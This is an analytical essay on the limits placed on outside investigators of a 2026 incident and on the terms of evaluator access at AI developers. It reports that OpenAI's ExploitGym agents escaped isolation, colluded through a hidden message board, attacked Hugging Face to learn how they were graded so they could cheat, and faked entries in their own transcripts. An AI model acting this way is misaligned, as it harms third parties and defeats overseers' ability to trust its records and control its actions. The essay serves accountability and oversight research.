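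Counting failed tests can also exaggerate the case against a company, because one mistake can make it fail several. Suppose a security manager learns on a Friday evening that someone has stolen an evaluator's password. She suspends all outside evaluators, forgets about customers with the same access, and doesn't write down her reasons until Tuesday. The restriction is too broad, treats similar users differently, and was explained late, but she was hiding nothing. It is more informative to see how her company responds when an evaluator points out the inconsistency. If theft is the real worry, the company will probably restrict the customers too or let the careful evaluators back in. If it does neither for months, haste no longer explains why it treats the two groups differently.

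## A worked case: the limits on the 2026 investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym graded their answers so that they could cheat.

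Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) admitted this on 21 July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) covered the pressure that soon followed and the company's promise to publish a technical report, for which it gave no date. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's CEO, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). METR proposed that independent researchers investigate such incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

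On 29 July, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, would assess how the models had behaved. It said their work would inform its own technical report. Public pressure may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI didn't say so. Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to make so much public, and calls the outside access voluntary. Because OpenAI could have refused access, it had a strong position when it settled the terms with METR and Redwood.

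### The limits and the reasons given

Two METR employees and one Redwood employee working under contract to METR carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credit. OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of the engagement, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Because of that agreement, the report lists its own limits more fully than most.

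OpenAI's comments went beyond confidentiality. In response, the investigators made corrections and also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR had said that OpenAI's review didn't change the tone of METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Limit | Whom it limited | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning | Readers | Intellectual property |
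| Some details of the main model's training and use, and some quantities | Readers | Intellectual property |
| No exact times for individual actions | Investigators and readers | Not feasible with the time and computing power available |
| No queries to the main model | Investigators and readers | OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either |
| Seven questions | Investigators and readers | None found |
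| Events from 26 June to 13 July | Investigators and readers | First administrator access to an internal system; last meaningful attack on Hugging Face |
| A partial set of transcripts, at first | Investigators | A complete set would take substantial additional time |
| The exact prompt is unpublished | Readers | None found |

What readers can see differs most from what the investigators saw when it comes to the agents' reasoning. The investigators read unredacted transcripts and put more than 100 raw excerpts in their private report to OpenAI. They had to paraphrase most of these for the public, so readers can't check the paraphrases against the originals. The investigators did mark phrases whose meaning they weren't sure of.

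OpenAI explained the main model's absence only by describing what it had done. In an update on 28 July, it said that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model "from research access", but it didn't say why. OpenAI probably considered the model dangerous, since agents running on it had just broken into another company, but this is an inference.

Six of the seven questions resemble ones METR had suggested in its 28 July proposal. They cover which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the bad behaviour.

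The investigators did not examine three subjects that METR had proposed: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The parties also ruled out questions about OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and how well the company had investigated and planned its repairs. Wijk and colleagues don't explain these exclusions or say who proposed each one. METR may have dropped some of these subjects itself because it expected to have only two days.

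OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day. Artifactory is a store of software packages, and the agents had been using OpenAI's copy as a message board. The investigators had no authority to confirm that this was the first such access. OpenAI said it chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Hugging Face says it cut off access that day, and the transcripts are consistent with that date.

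The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. This is a weakness of the report, but it is hard to classify as a restriction because the report doesn't say whether OpenAI would have let them use another company's model, or whether they asked.

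### How the access grew

OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. It invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

| | 29–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 80, then about 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Message-board entries | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Processing limit, in tokens per minute | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |

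The investigators needed the faster processing because they had only a few days to run their AI readers over an enormous amount of text. OpenAI also switched off the filters that had been blocking the investigators' work on hacking transcripts, and nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth.

On 3 August, the investigators sent OpenAI an optional request for broader data. They said they were happy to go ahead with what they had, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to have them go ahead with the existing data, saying it would need substantially more time to assemble everything. The investigators then traced a sample of messages and concluded that their 285 transcripts contained only a minority of the activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and offered the investigators a much more complete set.

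The final transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

This sequence is evidence that OpenAI was not trying to keep bad news out. The investigators had already offered to publish with the smaller set, and OpenAI could have accepted. Instead, it had its own staff confirm a weakness in the data it had supplied, then fixed most of the problem. The extra material also made the models look worse, because the investigators did not discover until their third visit that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts.

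The wider access is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI was protecting trade secrets. Throughout the investigation, OpenAI could show confidential material to three people under contract and still remove it from the report.

### The critics and the investigators

Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI about its security incidents, and on 31 August the company referred him to the outside investigation, among other sources. Casar (2026) answered that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". He objected that the investigators hadn't seen all of the models' output, and that the investigation's dates had kept them from examining the agents' message boards in May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

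The complaint about dates is accurate and concerns important events. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents first left each other messages on 12 May and first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters. The complaint about missing output is also accurate, but the gap was small by the third visit.

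Casar mostly describes what the limits prevented and doesn't claim to know why OpenAI set them. His letter also combines complaints about the investigators' access with a demand to publish the logs, though publishing them is riskier than giving investigators access.

Another objection is to the word "independent", which OpenAI used in its account of the incident. The investigators took no fee and stand by their conclusions. But OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and could redact the report, so the investigation lacked the independence of an official accident inquiry.

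The investigators wrote that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for similar investigations. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes METR thanking OpenAI for the transcripts and for conversations with staff. These statements predate October, when OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact.

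However, Wijk and colleagues repeat METR's earlier point about needing good relationships with companies in a footnote. They add that they were "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

The admission makes their general praise weak evidence, because investigators who hoped to encourage the next invitation would probably have been polite even about mediocre access. For the same reason, the lack of a complaint about the seven questions is little evidence that the investigators were content with them. The admission doesn't weaken specific facts, such as the number of transcripts.

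### Bayes' rule and the unavailable model

The main model's absence is the limit with the most evidence on either side, so it is a good case for Bayes' rule, which shows how much new evidence should change the probability of an explanation. A reader first gives each explanation a prior, its probability before considering the evidence. The reader then multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the new probabilities, called posteriors, which again add up to one.

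For a motive M and evidence E, with the sum taken over all the motives under consideration, the rule is:

P(M | E) = P(E | M) × P(M) ÷ Σ [P(E | M) × P(M)]

All the numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often developers withhold models for each motive. The exercise is useful because a reader has to state each assumption, and someone who disagrees can change one number and see whether the conclusion changes.

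The example starts with a probability of 0.5 that OpenAI's main motive was security, 0.3 that it was commercial and 0.2 that it was the schedule. The first piece of evidence is that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use the model either. The likelihood of this is 0.8 under a security motive, because a company worried about what a model might do has good reason to lock everyone out. It is 0.3 under a commercial motive, because a company guarding its secrets from visitors would more often leave its own staff with access. It is 0.2 under a schedule motive, because a company that only wanted to save time would have little reason to disrupt its own research.

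The second piece of evidence is that OpenAI labelled other redactions in the report as intellectual property. This shows it was thinking about trade secrets during the investigation, so the labelling is more likely under a commercial motive (0.7) than under a security or schedule motive (0.4 each).

| | Security | Commercial | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood that staff are also locked out | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
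| Prior × likelihood | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Posterior, after dividing by 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood of the other redactions | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Final posterior | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The lockout raises the probability of a security motive from 0.5 to 0.75, and the redactions lower it to 0.67. Security remains the best explanation, but a one-in-four chance of a commercial motive is too high to dismiss.

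The result depends heavily on the likelihood of 0.3 for a lockout under a commercial motive. Employees can leak secrets too, so a company that considered this model especially valuable might have given almost nobody access. The claim that staff were locked out also comes from OpenAI, and the investigators didn't check it. Someone who finds these points persuasive might raise the likelihood to 0.6, which gives 0.53 for security, 0.42 for commercial and 0.05 for schedule. Security and commercial motives are then close to a toss-up.

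Two readers who agree about what every piece of evidence shows can also favour different motives because they began with different probabilities. A reader with a lower opinion of OpenAI might begin with 0.3 for security and 0.5 for commercial. With the original likelihoods, that reader finishes at 0.44 and 0.48.

### Evidence that overlaps

The calculation multiplies the likelihoods for the two pieces of evidence, which is correct only if they're independent once the motive is known. Otherwise, the second likelihood has to account for the first piece. If one manager at OpenAI decided to keep everything about this model secret, the lockout and the redactions would both follow from that decision, and the redactions would add less evidence about the motive than the table shows.

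A more likely mistake is to count the same evidence repeatedly. Wijk and colleagues attribute limits or redactions to intellectual property in at least eight places. These include part of one agent's name, the length of the transcripts, and details of how often the agents' software containers reset. Each label is 1.75 times as likely under a commercial motive as under a security one (0.7 ÷ 0.4). Treating the eight as independent would put the probability of a commercial motive for withholding the model at about 95%, rather than the 26% in the table.

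The same reviewers were probably applying the same policy each time, so the labels are not independent pieces of evidence. They explain why OpenAI removed certain words from a report, but they are only indirect evidence of why it shut down a model almost a month earlier.

Security evidence can be double-counted in the same way. OpenAI said on 28 July that it had closed the model to researchers, the investigators quoted that statement, and OpenAI wrote in August that it had quarantined the model's weights. All three passages come from OpenAI's own account of a single decision.

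### Two motives at once

The table also assumes that OpenAI had exactly one main motive. OpenAI may have both feared what the model could do and wanted to protect an unusually capable research prototype.

To allow for this, a reader can add a mixed motive as a fourth explanation. In another illustrative calculation, the priors are 0.4 for security alone, 0.2 for commercial alone, 0.1 for schedule and 0.3 for security and commercial together. A company with both motives would be as likely to lock out its staff as one with a security motive (0.8), and as likely to label redactions as intellectual property as one with a commercial motive (0.7). The mixed motive then has the highest probability at 0.49, followed by security alone at 0.37, commercial alone at 0.12 and schedule at 0.02.

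The mixed explanation does well because it predicts both pieces of evidence. But it would do well in many cases because it can accommodate almost anything, so readers should be careful not to give it a high prior probability for that reason alone.

Applying Bayes' rule also won't reveal an explanation that nobody has listed. For instance, OpenAI may have sealed the model partly to preserve evidence. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models had carried out the attack, so an OpenAI lawyer could reasonably have wanted the model left untouched. Nothing public shows that this happened, but it would explain why OpenAI encrypted the model and kept it.

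### A verdict on each limit

Security is the most likely single motive for making the main model unavailable, and a mixture of security and commercial motives is quite plausible. Of the seven tests for pretext, the comparison with others who had similar access is the most useful here, and OpenAI passes it if its account is true. The timing is also evidence against pretext, because OpenAI announced the lockout a day before it agreed terms with the investigators.

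Usage logs could overturn this verdict. If they showed that OpenAI's researchers kept running the model in August while telling METR that nobody could, the security explanation would look much weaker. OpenAI says that after the incident it built a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and that its production set-up can reduce this more than a hundredfold. It doesn't name the model it tested. GPT-5.6 Sol would be the obvious choice, since it was still in use, but a reporter or a member of Congress could usefully ask which model it was.

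The cap of thirty raw excerpts was probably commercial, as OpenAI said. Even short excerpts can reveal something to a rival, because the agents often mentioned how much computing power they had left. The investigators had to replace those figures with phrases such as "large budget". This commercial concern explains why OpenAI would edit excerpts, but not why it would cap their number at thirty. The company may have wanted fewer excerpts to review, in which case the schedule also played a part.

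Fear of embarrassment is a less convincing explanation for the cap. The investigators chose which excerpts to keep, and OpenAI published more than a dozen of its own on the same day, several of them unflattering. One of these seems to be the raw version of a passage that the investigators had to paraphrase, in which an agent considers looking through the history of a software fix to help another agent. This overlap shows that the wording of the passage wasn't itself a secret. It doesn't imply that either side behaved badly, because the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

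A commercial motive is also the best explanation for the redacted training details. A developer's methods for training its most capable models are a standard example of a trade secret, and the investigators evidently knew the details they had to leave out. OpenAI did publish its general explanation, that the agents' unauthorised communication probably grew out of training them to work in teams. It may also have had a security concern, but it mentioned only intellectual property, and there's no reason to attribute the redactions to security instead.

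The missing timestamps look like a matter of time and resources. OpenAI said it wasn't feasible to reconstruct the times of every action in some 1,300 transcripts. It did retrieve exact times for 20 actions at the investigators' request, but that was a much smaller job. The investigators used those times to check their own estimates, which in a larger test were typically within about 12 seconds of the right time, though a few were hours off. A company trying to obscure the order of events would be unlikely to help confirm it. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI lacked the capacity or preferred to use it elsewhere, and only the second would be a schedule motive.

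OpenAI said it supplied only some of the transcripts because assembling more would take too long. This is also believable, because the limit ended once its staff had assembled a nearly complete set, within two weeks of the first request. The schedule probably explains the two-day limit on the visit, which OpenAI also relaxed. OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation, and the investigators described the period as unusually busy for its staff.

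The dates are only partly convincing. The end date fits an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and outside evidence supports it, but the start date fits less well. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company rebuilt Artifactory after the June break-in, and agents used a separate flaw to get out in July. An investigation of the July attack alone could therefore have started on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its tests. An investigation into where the behaviour came from should have started in May, because the main model trained during the period when agents already had a message board and internet access.

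The choice of 26 June did little to restrict the investigators, since they saw only one transcript from before July. Leaving out May mattered much more because it kept them from examining the training of an unreleased model, which OpenAI had commercial reasons to protect, and a period when the company had missed warnings. It also kept the two-day investigation manageable. OpenAI described the events of May and of 13 to 19 July in its own report, so it wasn't hiding that they had happened. OpenAI gave a reason for the dates, but that reason explains the end date better than the start date, and the main motive remains uncertain.

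The evidence on the seven questions is even thinner, so the right entry is "motive undetermined". The schedule could explain why the list was short. A commercial motive could explain why it left out how training produced the behaviour, and concern for reputation could explain why it left out how well OpenAI had responded. The question of whether the agents would have done something worse may have been dropped for a practical reason, because the best way to answer it would have been to run new experiments on a model that nobody could use. The question that OpenAI added had a factual basis, although it might look self-serving because it invited the investigators to blame the test. Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and the investigators concluded that this had driven agents to look for ways to cheat.

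The unpublished prompt is the only one of these limits that a reporter is known to have asked OpenAI about directly without getting an answer. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the prompt, asked the company about it, and suggested that OpenAI might not consider changes to the prompt an important security measure. The investigators did describe the instructions, which told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Companies ignore many press questions, so this silence counts only slightly against OpenAI and doesn't favour any particular motive.

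## Asking for access terms that make reasons checkable

The report on the Hugging Face attack lists questions that the investigators didn't examine, but not who ruled them out or why. Evaluators are most likely to get such explanations if they ask before the work starts, while the developer still wants them to sign a contract. They can propose terms that require the developer to explain its refusals and let outsiders check the explanations.

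### Terms that leave a record

The most useful term requires the developer to give a written, dated reason for each refusal, stating the item refused, the harm it fears and who made the decision. If the evaluator complains in public six months later, readers can check whether the developer's explanation matches the reason it gave before the dispute.

Company lawyers would object, fairly, that the notes could become evidence in a lawsuit, that a frank description of a weakness could help an attacker, and that writing up every small refusal would take staff time. An evaluator could accept the reason in confidence, publish only its general category, and ask for notes only where a refusal affects one of its conclusions. That would reduce the workload and the danger of leaks, but not the legal risk, so a developer that expects to be in court may still say no.

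A written reason helps readers only if the evaluator has the right to disclose limits on its access. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, for example, even the agreement's own terms were confidential.

Each redaction should carry a label, such as "trade secret", "security" or "privacy". If two labels apply, the developer should say whether either reason would have been enough alone. This would have helped readers assess the redactions that Anthropic explained to a British parliamentary committee by citing both commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is close to a labelling system. But Anthropic gave one explanation for all the redactions, so readers can't tell whether it applied equally to every item.

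A developer that refuses one kind of access should have to offer another or explain why no other kind would be safe. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the auditing team, on site, or having an AI system summarise it. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms.

Finally, the evaluator needs to be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision and is allowed to see the disputed material. An appeal requires this second person to take responsibility for the reason for the limit, and they may notice that it doesn't fit the request.

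### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the METR team workspace, company equipment and use of its internal tools. Boero (2026) reported for a French technology site, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, that the company can't veto the team's conclusions. But it can require narrow redactions of sensitive material.

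OpenAI negotiated different terms with each of its four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main ones. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its terms matter less to the public. Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in more detail.

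| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason for each refusal | None found | None found | None found |
| Right to disclose limits | METR can say whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether a finding depended on it | Apollo can explain its conditions and name questions it couldn't assess | Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions |
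| Redactions | Narrow, by Anthropic's account; any non-public information, in METR's November reports | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Duty to offer an alternative | None found | None found | None found |
| Appeal | None found | OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover dispute resolution | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board safety committee |

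"Narrow" is hard to reconcile with METR's November assessment, in which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR may have done that work under separate terms, or Anthropic may have removed only a small amount of very important material. Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, the British committee could ask about them and get Anthropic's reasons in writing. A tester's right to disclose limits can therefore lead a developer to explain them even when the contract doesn't require it.

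METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its review of the company's claims about automated research, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement, like the critical review that Anthropic left unredacted, is slight evidence that the company wasn't suppressing unwelcome conclusions.

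Apollo's agreement is the only one of the three known to rule out a particular motive for redaction. The clause is hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding often contains confidential details that OpenAI can object to instead. Apollo could still look for a pattern in the redactions. Suppose half the passages in a draft are unfavourable and OpenAI asks for ten redactions. If OpenAI ignored how the passages made it look, eight or more of the ten would be unfavourable only about 5% of the time. Even that result could have an innocent explanation, since a finding that a safeguard failed may rest on more internal detail than a finding that it worked.

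Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is reasonable because an engineer may misremember something or describe another team's work inaccurately, and a formal statement gives outsiders something to hold the company to. But the rule also lets OpenAI decide which uncomfortable remarks become public. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers know that something is missing but not what it is.

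Transluce has editorial control of its report, whereas OpenAI's 2025 terms required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can raise concerns with the committee directly. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. Transluce's announcement doesn't give OpenAI's reason for that restriction. OpenAI might fear revealing a dangerous ability before it has safeguards, or it might want to keep an unreleased product secret. A label on each withheld result could help distinguish these reasons, but the agreement applies one rule to all such results.

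### The September pledge

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors' access was narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an assessor might learn what worried staff.

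Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint would probably hesitate to approach Apollo, especially after the October dismissals.

OpenAI describes the pilot more favourably. Assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

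EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. It quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article doesn't say where Meinke made the remark, so it needs confirmation. If it is accurate, Apollo will struggle to assess two of the claims it set out to examine: that models haven't tried to subvert their developer during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

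OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained why the pilot differs from the pledge. It came closest when it told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". A company could reasonably start small with an unfamiliar arrangement. But Anthropic faced the same lack of standards when it gave METR employee-like access a month earlier, so something else must explain at least part of the difference between the two companies.

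Reuters reported one possible explanation in October, before either company had announced its terms. According to people familiar with the negotiations, both developers worried that embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's published protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which fit that commercial worry but would also fit a sincere fear of leaks that could help an attacker.

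Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with external evaluators, and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. He finds the claim about the accord plausible but thinks the company appears to be retreating from that promise. He still welcomes the pilot, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it. The omission is only slight evidence of a retreat, because press teams have reason to cite the commitment a project meets and leave out the one it doesn't, whatever the company plans to do next.

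OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and deeper access, which should provide better evidence of why OpenAI limited the pilot. If OpenAI does widen access, its explanation that it needed time to develop the arrangement will look stronger, but if the limits stay the same, it will need another reason for them.

### What the evaluators asked for

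Six days after Altman's pledge, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), all in a personal capacity. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio, who have an interest in getting better terms.

The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company, with full editorial control and no other significant business with it.
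2. Companies should use several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and to speak to the company's board without a filter.
4. Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue in spite of them.
5. Evaluators should have the access of the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff, except where customers' or other third parties' data needs protection.

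OpenAI's pilot meets some of these conditions. It uses four organisations, and Transluce can go to the board's safety committee. The limits on staff conversations fall short of the fifth condition. The pilot may also fall short of the first. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which supports its independence, but an evaluator that OpenAI could buy isn't as clearly independent as a nonprofit.

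The letter would help much less with judging motive. It allows redactions to protect intellectual property, security, privacy, public safety and customers' information, through a time-limited process. It doesn't require the company to say which of these interests each redaction protects, or to give reasons when it refuses access. A developer could therefore meet all five conditions without readers knowing whether it had removed a paragraph to protect the public or its market share.

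Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses a different problem, how to ensure that evaluators' new access to companies' operations produces useful results. An evaluator can have a desk, a badge and a login and still learn little if nobody has decided what the visit is meant to establish. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

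Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around a safety claim that evaluators try to verify or disprove. This would also make refusals easier to judge. Suppose a developer claims it would notice if a model planned sabotage in its reasoning. An evaluator can't check that properly without the raw chain of thought, so refusing to share it leaves the claim untested. Withholding a list of data suppliers would hinder the test much less. If evaluators state which claim each request would help them test, a developer can't easily dismiss the important requests as curiosity.

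### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside evaluation, although it is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could cause large-scale harm, they agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model and to give those evaluators adequate access, information and time.

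The Code lets a company do without outside evaluators only if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through assessment, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The company has to justify using either exception in the model report it sends to the EU's AI Office.

Neither exception mentions trade secrets or launch dates. A company that skips outside testing for either reason would have to claim an exception that doesn't apply, and others could contradict it. If it told the AI Office that no evaluator was available, METR or Apollo could reply that nobody had asked them. But the company gives its justification to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary of the report. A company that invites an evaluator for five days doesn't need an exception, though the AI Office could object that five days was inadequate.

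Under the Code, once a model is on the market, signatories should also give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer could probably meet its duty to disclose evaluators' involvement with a sentence that names METR and describes its role, without explaining why METR had three weeks and not six. The Act requires more explanation for redactions. A developer may redact the documents it publishes under the Act to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

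Those are effectively labelled redactions, and a court could later use the preserved text to check the labels. But the rule covers only the developer's own documents. When Anthropic has METR remove a passage from a report that METR publishes, SB 53 doesn't require either of them to explain the removal.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has a more complete procedure, for data held by online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who study risks to society can apply to a national regulator, which vets them and asks the platform for the data. The platform has 15 days to object, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets.

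A platform that objects must propose another way of providing the data or different data that would be enough for the research. The regulator then has another 15 days to decide. According to the law's preamble, a platform's commercial interests shouldn't lead it to refuse data that the research needs. Under a rule like this, when Facebook offered the New York University researchers its own collection of election ads in 2021, a regulator would have decided whether that collection could answer their question.

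Article 40 is less useful for judging motive because it puts security and trade secrets under the same ground for objecting, so a platform can cite that ground without revealing which one it was worried about. It also gives nobody a right to test an unreleased AI model, but evaluators can include its deadlines, its duty to propose an alternative and its use of an outside decision-maker in their contracts.

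### A model request form

The evaluator would complete the first two lines of this form for each important request, and the developer would answer the rest.

| Question | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Which safety claim will this access help to test? | Shows what a refusal would leave unchecked |
| Which model version, documents, staff and number of days do you need? | Creates a baseline for measuring any restriction |
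| Do you grant this, grant part of it or refuse? (No answer within ten business days counts as a refusal.) | Stops a delay from passing as no decision |
| What harm would the access cause, and how? | Rules out one-word answers such as "security" |
| Is the concern security, commercial, schedule, staffing, law or something else? | Gives the public a category even if the details stay secret |
| If you chose more than one, which would have been enough alone? | Looks for the main motive |
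| If a law or a government request applies, which agency made it, and when? | Lets someone ask the agency |
| Which employees, customers or other evaluators already have this access? | Reveals unequal treatment |
| Who decided, and on what date? | Fixes the reason before any dispute |
| What alternative do you offer, and would it still test the claim? | Separates fear of theft from fear of the findings |
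| What would end the restriction, and when will you review it? | Makes it harder to replace one objection with another |
| Which of these answers may the evaluator publish? | Gets the reason to readers |
| Who will hear an appeal, and by what date? | Brings in someone who didn't make the decision |

A good answer can be short. A developer might write, "The model's reasoning reveals our training method, and we would refuse to send it out for that reason alone. Two of your staff can read it in our office from 1 March." The developer has openly given a commercial reason and offered a workable alternative, so the evaluator could proceed with the test.

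A developer could also fill in every line without giving its real reason. If it mainly fears bad publicity, it can write that the transcripts contain trade secrets, which may be true. Asking which reason would have been enough alone is meant to prevent this, but an executive can answer falsely, and outsiders would need internal messages to prove the lie. The lie would at least be in writing under the executive's name, which might deter some people.

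A developer can also evade without lying. It can offer an alternative that it knows the evaluator can't use, such as a reading room open only during the week when the evaluator's team is testing another company's model. It can have lawyers write one broad paragraph about confidentiality and paste it into every form. It can approve each request so late that the answers arrive after the launch. Evaluators can catch some of this by comparing the forms they receive from one developer over a year, or by sharing them with each other if their contracts allow it. Identical wording in reply to very different requests would suggest that nobody had considered them individually.

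The easiest way for a developer to avoid giving reasons is to limit requests in advance. It can agree to a scope so narrow that the evaluator has no grounds to request the important material, or choose an evaluator that rarely asks for much. The contract should therefore list the subjects that the developer excluded from the start, with a reason for each. Even then, a developer that never mentions an internal model won't have to explain why no outsider has tested it.
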